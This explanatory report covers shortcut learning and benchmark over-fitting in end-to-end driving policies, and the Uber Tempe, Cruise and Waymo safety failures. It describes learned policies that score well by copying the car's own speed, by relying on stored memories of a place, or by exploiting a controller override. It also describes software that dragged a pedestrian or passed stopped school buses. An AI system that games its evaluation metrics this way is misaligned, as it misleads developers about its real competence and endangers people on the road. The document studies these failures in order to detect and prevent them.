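Codevilla and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether more data would fix the problem. An expert driving program with full knowledge of the simulated town supplied 100 hours of demonstrations. Their benchmark, NoCrash, sets 25 trips at each of three traffic levels, and a trip fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. The results below are for empty streets, in a town and weather absent from the training data.

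| Outcome, % of trips | 10 hours of training data | 100 hours of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90.7 | 55.3 |
| Hit a fixed object | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Ran out of time | 4.0 | 42.0 |

With more data, the car hit fewer things but got stuck ten times as often. In a separate count, the share of trips that timed out after the car sat for at least eight seconds without accelerating also rose with the amount of data. The researchers argue that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add more of the same and strengthen the correlation between standing still and staying still.

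The effect is less regular than the table suggests. In the same new town under familiar weather, success on empty streets rose from 66% to 72% with the larger dataset. Success rates in dense traffic also varied by up to 42% across twelve training runs that differed only in their random seeds. But when the team averaged over four training runs per dataset size, 10 hours of data still gave the best results in most conditions.

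### Planning without a camera

By 2023, developers of end-to-end systems commonly tested their planners on nuScenes, the dataset of real driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. In the usual test, a planner predicts the car's positions over the next three seconds, and the score is the average distance between those positions and where the human driver went. A second score counts how often the planned path overlaps another road user.

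In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that uses no camera or lidar, which they called an "impractical toy". Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity, its acceleration and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based system that detects objects and road markings before it plans. VAD collided slightly less often, in 0.14% of cases compared with 0.19%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

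The toy model succeeded partly because of the field's standard inputs. One of these, the command, is "turn left" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds, so it partly reveals where the car went. Adding the command cut the model's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past positions, which a human driver had produced, and scored every system with the same code. They also added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross a kerb. "Ego status" is the field's term for the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate.

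| Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Kerb crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Small network, own motion only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

On the usual error measure, both camera-only systems did worse than a rule that drives straight on at the current speed. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, where that rule works well. The kerb measure separates the planners better. UniAD, the other leading camera-based system, crossed kerbs about half as often as the small network.

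A blind network's good score shows that the test doesn't require sight, but the full systems might still use their cameras, so Li and colleagues tested the trained VAD with blank images. Its object detection failed completely, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and falsely set the car's speed to zero, the error jumped to 6.16 metres because VAD planned for the car to barely move. When they set the speed to 100 metres per second, it planned paths that ended hundreds of metres away.

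Both checks take little compute. Zhai's network trained on a single graphics card, and blanking a camera feed takes no training. Either check would have exposed the shortcut in the first systems that developers scored this way.

### How recordings hide the fault

In an open-loop test, the speed and acceleration in every frame come from the human driver, who was looking at the road. If a child steps out and the driver brakes, the next frames show the car slowing down. A policy that continues the deceleration scores well without detecting the child, because it copies the driver's reaction a fraction of a second late, but it has no reaction to copy when it drives alone.

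Open-loop tests also don't show how errors accumulate. Suppose a policy errs in one frame in a thousand on a one-minute drive of 600 frames. Tested against a recording, it makes 0.6 errors on average, because the next frame always puts the car back where the human had it. In a closed loop, suppose the first error takes the car somewhere the recordings never went, and the policy is wrong from then on. The chance that this has happened by frame t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which adds up to an expected 149 wrong frames over the drive, or about a quarter of it. For an error rate ε and T frames, the expected number of errors is εT in an open loop and about εT²/2 in a closed loop as long as εT is small, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the closed-loop errors.

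This is a worst case, since real policies sometimes recover. But recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovery. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason errors grow in its cloned policy.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that the fault lies in the choice of test scenes and metrics and that the tests are valuable because they are fast. Later evidence partly supports this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores and found that the average distance error did not predict how well seven systems drove in simulation (a rank correlation of −0.36, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A newer score based on safety rules had a rank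 correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving across eight systems, but that is a small sample, and the systems differ in more than their planning.

### Tests in which the car drives

The newer score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real recordings from which its developers removed the scenes that a constant speed would solve. The policy sees one moment and plans four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Each plan receives

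score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC falls to zero for a serious collision that is the car's fault and DAC is zero if the car leaves the road. The other terms reward time to spare before a collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). A plan that is perfect except for making only 60% of the possible progress gets 10/12, or 83 out of 100, so timid driving costs little.

NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing, because the policy gets no feedback on the results of its plan. Its second version adds a stage that starts from shifted positions, with computer-generated camera views and traffic that reacts. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and runs in the CARLA simulator on 220 short routes, each built around a difficulty such as a car cutting in. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence (0.5 for hitting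 a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light).

The original trick failed in these tests. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists a driving score of 18.1 and no completed routes for Zhai's network on Bench2Drive. Every route there starts from a standstill, so the network can't infer anything from the car's initial speed.

Systems with cameras have meanwhile improved a great deal. The best now score above 90 on the first version of NAVSIM, which *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes as largely saturated. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight policies on Bench2Drive. The best policy that drove from sensors, TFv6, scored 94.5 and completed 86% of the routes.

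### Over-fitting to the benchmark

A policy may score highly on these tests without tracking the traffic around it. Löwens and colleagues took a strong camera-based planner and replaced its current view of the scene with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. This data includes the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not where any car or pedestrian is now.

| Input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
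|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| Own motion and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Own motion and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

On NAVSIM, a policy that relied on memories scored almost as well as one that could see the current scene. It drove cautiously where traffic is usually dense, and it kept braking if the car was already braking when the scene began and its memories included a pedestrian crossing. NAVSIM's four-second test is too short for this to go wrong often. On Bench2Drive's longer routes, the policy lost nearly half its score. Removing Pittsburgh from the camera-based planner's training data did not lower its score there, so the planner had not simply memorised the test locations, and the weakness lies in what NAVSIM tests.

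Full simulation also has loopholes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues wrote a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On a common ten-route subset of Bench2Drive it scored 48.6, against 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD. One reason is that the benchmark's standard controller often replaces the policy's steering with its own. Without this override, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's was almost unchanged at 52.5. The benchmark's comfort score also mainly measured how long a car stood still (a correlation of 0.97 across the eight policies), so the policies that got stuck most received the best comfort scores.

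Tuning a driving system to one metric can make it worse on another. Li's team found that UniAD's final step, which moves the planned path away from other road users, cut the collision rate on nuScenes from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of kerb crossings from 1.7% to 7.8%. SafeDrive, a system designed to be cautious, ranks third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly.

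The clearest evidence of over-fitting comes from testing policies on altered scenes. CARLA benchmarks usually test policies on the kinds of situation they trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduced 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair share the same place and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA situation and the other an altered version of it. Across seven learned policies, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. The success rate of a hand-written expert program with access to the simulator's internal state fell by only 1.8%, so the altered routes were solvable.

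Some of the alterations were small. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, dropped from a perfect score at roadworks to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, did poorly at the original roadworks and failed completely without the warning sign, although the obstacle was still in plain view. These policies had apparently learned to change lane when a particular object was present, rather than to avoid whatever was in the way. The four strongest policies fell from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually bearing a photograph of a street, was placed across the road.

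Replacing pedestrians with animals, or putting stickers and snow on stop signs, reduced those four policies' combined scores by only 7%. Gerstenecker's team don't claim that results from CARLA carry over to real roads. The pairs do show that a high score on familiar scenes, like the German car detector's in Karlsruhe, is weak evidence of good performance on unfamiliar ones.

### Remedies

The most direct way to stop a policy from copying the last action is to withhold the car's speed and earlier positions, or to blank them at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on them. Random blanking helped in two of de Haan's simpler tasks but in only one of the three Atari games. Removing the inputs altogether deprives the policy of information it needs to drive, and it may not stop the copying, because a policy that sees several camera frames in a row can infer its own motion from them.

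Codevilla's team kept the speed as an input but also trained the network to estimate it from the image. This pushes the image-processing part of the network to represent things that affect speed, such as free space and traffic lights. In a new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Perturbing the steering during data collection addresses drift. While the expert drove, Codevilla's software occasionally pushed the steering to one side for between half a second and two seconds. The training data left out the push and kept the expert's correction, which gave the policy examples of recovery. These examples teach a policy how to return to its lane, but not when to start moving after a stop. Policies trained on this data still had the inertia problem, so the method evidently does not cure it.

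An older method called DAgger deals with both problems. The policy drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. If the policy waited at a green light, the expert would soon label hundreds of frames "go". This can take a lot of the expert's time. De Haan's team needed hundreds of labels for their easiest task and tens of thousands for the one-legged robot. Their own method needs fewer. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, test it with different subsets, and keep the subset that has the highest total score. In the two simplest tasks, this found the true causes within tens of trials. The method requires inputs that separate cleanly into distinct factors, and the team had not tried it on realistic driving.

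Reinforcement learning after imitation addresses the cause more directly, because the policy experiences the results of its own actions and is no longer rewarded for matching a driver. If the reward is for progress, a car that never moves off receives none. The policy's behaviour then depends on the reward, and mistakes in reward design cause failures of their own. There is little evidence on how well this works for driving. In Codevilla's comparison on an older CARLA test, with other road users in a new town and weather, a policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning completed 62% of trips, compared with 42% for an earlier policy that only imitated and 90% for Codevilla's improved imitator. In the 2026 re-run of Bench2Drive, the one policy trained by reinforcement learning, CaRL, scored 81.8 with direct access to the simulator's data, well below the 94.5 that TFv6 reached from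 sensors.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that, apart from expensive expert labelling, each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. For the robot policy it studies, copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes that solution.

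## Two pedestrian crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 6 metres. Both vehicles logged their software's computations, so investigators could follow each crash in fractions of a second. The logs show errors in recognising or tracking a person, a task usually done by a learned component, but also that much of the harm came from hand-written rules and human decisions about what to do with the output.

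The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the timeline of the Tempe crash in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the San Francisco crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two reports into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

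### Tempe: the last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving software and put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. The software used radar, lidar and cameras to detect objects. It labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and planned the car's movements accordingly.

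| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her about 107 m ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating | Kept its speed |
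| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her; withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the wheel |

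The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's path by combining its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, with a typical goal for its label, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle. The predictions were wrong because the software discarded the history whenever the label changed and treated her as a new object. The history would have shown that she was moving sideways. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software gave her that label's goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, at right angles to her real path.

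Even the correct label would have helped only partly, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a marked crossing. It could still use a pedestrian's observed movement to predict a crossing elsewhere, but only if the label stayed the same long enough for it to build up a history of that movement.

The braking rules then used up the remaining time. Uber's software capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. If it still could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber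 had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

Without the delay, the car would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. By simple arithmetic, this would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because Uber's limits made the braking force build up slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

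The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard in such an emergency. She streamed a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection, which means by about 2.1 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car in time.

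### The label and what Uber's system did with it

The NTSB does not specify which parts of Uber's software were learned, but developers nearly always use learned components to label objects from camera and lidar data. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when there was still ample time to stop. If Uber used a learned component to label objects, that component's error was that it kept changing her label and never labelled her as a pedestrian.

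The wrong labels might have been harmless if the system had kept the tracking history, because an object drifting sideways into the car's lane at walking pace is a reason to brake whether it is labeled a vehicle or a pedestrian. Engineers had chosen to discard that history, not to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, and to delay emergency braking. More training data for the classifier would not have changed these design decisions.

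Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With emergency braking on and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In most cases, slowing down gave her time to walk clear without the car stopping completely. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test in Britain with a dummy pushing a bicycle also found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

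The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but did not use it to supervise her properly.

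### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto that crossing against the signal, walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

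Cruise's prediction component, a deep-learning model, correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the robotaxi's lane by the time the car arrived. The car therefore accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. Koopman argues that speeding up towards a pedestrian is risky even when the prediction is correct, because the car has less time to react to a surprise. He adds that the acceleration may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down or take other necessary care.

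About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the prediction component output paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software compared each path with the robotaxi's route but did not consider the two paths together, and neither comparison gave a reason to slow down. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet before she tumbled over its roof and landed in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi's software tracked and classified her only intermittently after the first second, and it last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. A less specific check detected something in the road ahead, and the software started to brake 0.25 seconds before impact. The robotaxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

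Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her even earlier, when the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Gentle, steady braking of about 1.3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance. Exponent's claim is more plausible for human drivers, who typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

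### Pulling over with a person underneath

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit and where. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop, while a side impact could lead the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead. The software located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the woman was so low and close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg in view, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

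The car moved only because of a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, so under the rule it should have stayed where it was, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled in Cruise's digital map, and the software still directed the car to pull over. The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

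A simple mechanical check stopped the car. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. Koopman notes that without this check the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres. Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

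The failure to classify her is therefore a poor explanation of the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so Exponent found that the intermittent label made no difference to the response after the impact. The wrong position did affect that response. The rule that used this position also let the car move without confirmation from a person, which was a human design choice. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made this choice under pressure from earlier criticism of robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic.

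More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. The staff who briefed the regulators relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### Whether "black swan" is a fair description

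A black-swan input must be rare and absent from the training data as well as consequential. The Tempe crash was consequential, but the situation is hard to call unusual. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside marked crossings, and the operators' training covered such pedestrians. The NTSB wrote that people crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city.

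The exact combination was rarer, because this pedestrian was also pushing a bicycle at night. But even if the fleet encountered someone like her only once in every 10,000 runs, the chance of encountering no one like her in 50,000 runs would be e^(−5), or about 0.7%. The public record does not show what Uber used for training, so the dataset could have lacked such a person. If it did, that was probably because nobody had selected or labelled the recordings, rather than because the fleet had never encountered one.

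Uber's later work supports the same conclusion. In a simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. The developers already knew which case they had to solve, so this is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. But it shows that the technology could handle this situation six months after the crash.

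The San Francisco crash is a better candidate for a black-swan input than the Tempe crash. Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and its chief executive called it an "edge case". Few driving datasets will include a person who crosses one lane, stops in the next, and is then thrown back into the first.

The full sequence was rare enough to deserve the name, but its parts were not. Pedestrians get stuck between lanes, cars hit people in neighbouring lanes, and people end up on the ground in front of vehicles. The dragging required only a person on the ground in front of the vehicle. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it described the defect as one that could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US vehicle safety regulator. The description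 did not mention a second car. Koopman argues that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

### A governor for the Tempe car

The simplest governor for a classifier blocks any label whose confidence is below a threshold. Luckcuck also proposes governors that track the output over time. His example is a classifier that switches between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" when a person pushes a bicycle across the road. If it has not settled on one label within a given time, the car should slow down and prepare to stop. He does not mention Tempe or set a time limit, but the rule can be tested against the crash log.

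"Settled" first needs a definition. Suppose a label counts as settled when it is "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "bicycle" and has lasted for one second. The governor starts a clock when the sensors first detect an object, and brakes if the time limit T passes with no settled label:

brake if (time since first detection > T) and (label not settled)

The table gives results for three limits, assuming that the governor keeps braking once it has started and that the woman is standing still in the car's path. "Ordinary braking" is 3.4 metres per second squared, about half of Uber's maximum. Both columns include Uber's original limit on how quickly braking could build up.

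| Time limit | Braking starts before impact | Distance left | Ordinary braking | Uber's maximum braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.6 seconds | 88 m | Stops 23 m short | Stops 46 m short |
| 2 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 68 m | Stops 3 m short | Stops 26 m short |
| 3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 48 m | Hits her at 24 mph | Stops 6 m short |

The rule would have prevented the crash without hard braking if its limit had been two seconds or less, but a four-second limit would have had no effect because the "bicycle" label had lasted a full second by then.

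Small changes to the definition would also have defeated the rule. The label "other" lasted from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, so if "other" counted as a result, the classifier would have been treated as settled early, without having identified the pedestrian. Uber's software also treated each newly labelled detection as a new object, and no label lasted longer than 1.2 seconds. A governor that relied on those object records would have restarted its clock with each new label and never reached a two-second limit. It would have needed its own record that the detections labelled "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" were the same object.

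The rule checks whether a label is stable, not whether it is right, so the governor would not have acted if the classifier had called her a vehicle throughout. If the governor released the brakes as soon as a label settled, it would have released them when the label became "bicycle", 1.6 seconds before the actual time of impact, although the car would by then have been slower and farther from her.

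### The price in false stops

Most objects that confuse a classifier are harmless. Suppose a car passes 100 objects per mile, and one in 10,000 is harmless but leaves the classifier undecided for two seconds. The governor would then brake needlessly once every 100 miles. Over Uber's 50,000 runs of the Tempe route, about 560,000 miles in total, it would brake needlessly about 5,600 times, compared with the one fatal crash that occurred on that route. Both rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones from driving logs.

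Needless braking is also dangerous. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms, but a car that often slows for no visible reason would presumably be rear-ended more often. If one in 1,000 of the 5,600 slowdowns led to a rear-end crash, the governor would cause five or six crashes. Most would probably be far less serious than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph.

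Uber's one-second delay was a kind of governor, a hand-written rule that could overrule a braking decision. It guarded against false alarms but made missing a pedestrian more dangerous. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for nonexistent hazards after removing the delay. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is only weak evidence about unnecessary hard braking at 45 mph.

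Developers can have the car brake gently at first, so that it loses little speed if the braking proves unnecessary. If the software settled on a label one second after ordinary braking began, the car would have lost only about 5 mph. Developers can also have the software ignore objects far from the car's path, but this filter can easily be too strict. In Tempe, the software did not place the woman even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits.

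A shield is a stricter form of governor. Engineers specify a safety property, such as "never reach an unidentified object while still moving", and an algorithm uses a model of the car and its surroundings to generate the shield, a program that replaces any action that would break the property. Luckcuck prefers this kind of formally specified enforcement because an ordinary hand-written monitor would need much the same checking as the software it monitors.

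Within Uber's braking limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. A shield for that property could therefore wait until the car was 42 metres from the object and then brake as hard as the limits allowed. This would cause fewer false stops than a two-second clock, because many labels would have stabilised by then, but the remaining false stops would be harsher. The mathematical guarantee covers only the model that the engineers wrote, and that model also has to specify which objects to brake for. At 42 metres, Uber's software had labelled the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. A shield that used that label would have let the car continue, while one that treated every bicycle in the next lane as an obstacle would never let the car pass a cyclist at speed.

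A governor for the San Francisco robotaxi would have been much easier to specify. After contact with anything that might be a person, it would keep the car still until somebody had checked where that person was. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance to allow this check. False alarms would do little harm, because collisions are rare and the car has already stopped, although it might block a lane for a few minutes. Cruise's recall made a narrower change to the same part of the software, and the company said a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

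### Harm when nothing has broken

Neither vehicle had a fault in the usual engineering sense. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. The older safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that does not meet its specification. A car can satisfy the standard and still hit a pedestrian whom its specification did not account for.

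ISO 21448 covers that gap. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which the National Academies describe as the risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets situations beyond its capabilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The International Organization for Standardization published a preliminary version in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and the full standard in 2022.

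The standard divides situations according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a marked crossing whom the car reliably detects | A pedestrian crossing elsewhere whom the software is not designed to expect |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar object that the car happens to avoid | A person under the car whom the collision software places beside it |

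Developers start with the known unsafe situations. They can redesign the system, add a safeguard such as a governor, or restrict where and when the car drives, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must look for unknown unsafe situations by driving on roads, running simulations and analysing the design. Once they find one, they can address it in the same ways. Nobody can count the situations still undiscovered, so developers must argue from the results of their search that few are left.

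Under this scheme, the Tempe situation was known and unsafe. Uber knew that people crossed roads mid-block and trained its operators for it, but its software did not include mid-block crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians. Its main safeguard was an operator it did not supervise properly. The NTSB criticised Uber for managing a foreseeable limitation badly, not for failing to foresee it. Searching the driving logs for objects whose labels kept changing, or running a track test with a dummy and a bicycle, might have revealed the loss of tracking history.

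Cruise apparently did not know that its car could drag a pedestrian until it happened in San Francisco, but engineers could have found the problem without anticipating the first collision, with the Nissan. They could have listed the places where a person might be after a collision, including under the car, and tested whether the car stayed still with a dummy in each place.

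## Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and closed freeways, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled its robotaxi software three times between December 2025 and June 2026, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, slowed for a flooded road without stopping, and entered closed freeway lanes. None of the three recall filings reports an injury. But these failures recurred across thousands of cars running the same software, which raises the question of how a developer can tell whether a fix has worked. The single crashes in Tempe and San Francisco did not raise that question.

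In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software itself, so it had finished installing the school bus fix three weeks before it filed the report.

### The prediction change behind the school bus recall

A school bus in Texas signals a stop with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. State law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

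Two parts of the software combined to cause this. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and this feature had not previously caused the problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car past the bus to get out of the way.

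For example, the prediction component might predict that the bus will pull away from the kerb. Making room for the bus would be courteous at an ordinary bus stop, but here it would send the car past children getting off. Waymo does not specify which predictions went wrong. The new method may have been more accurate on average, because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny share of driving.

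Testing either part alone would probably have revealed nothing. A better test would run the old and new releases on the same encounters with stopped buses and compare what the car does. The filing does not describe Waymo's tests of the August release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on, the first case Waymo knows of |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations for the behaviour |
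| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such passes and find the fault |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board considers how often human drivers pass buses, and decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

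After the fix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but does not describe them.

This fault cannot explain every pass. The faulty release was not in wide use until mid-September, but the Austin school district has videos of Waymo cars passing its buses since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Atlanta schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing, which implies that some passes had happened before the increase.

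Waymo gave a different explanation for an incident in Atlanta, where a car drove around the front of a bus as students were getting off. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. Changing the priority between waiting and moving would not help a car that had not detected the signals.

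### Passes after the update

On 20 November the school district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) adds that five of them happened after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because Waymo did not finish the update until 17 November. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

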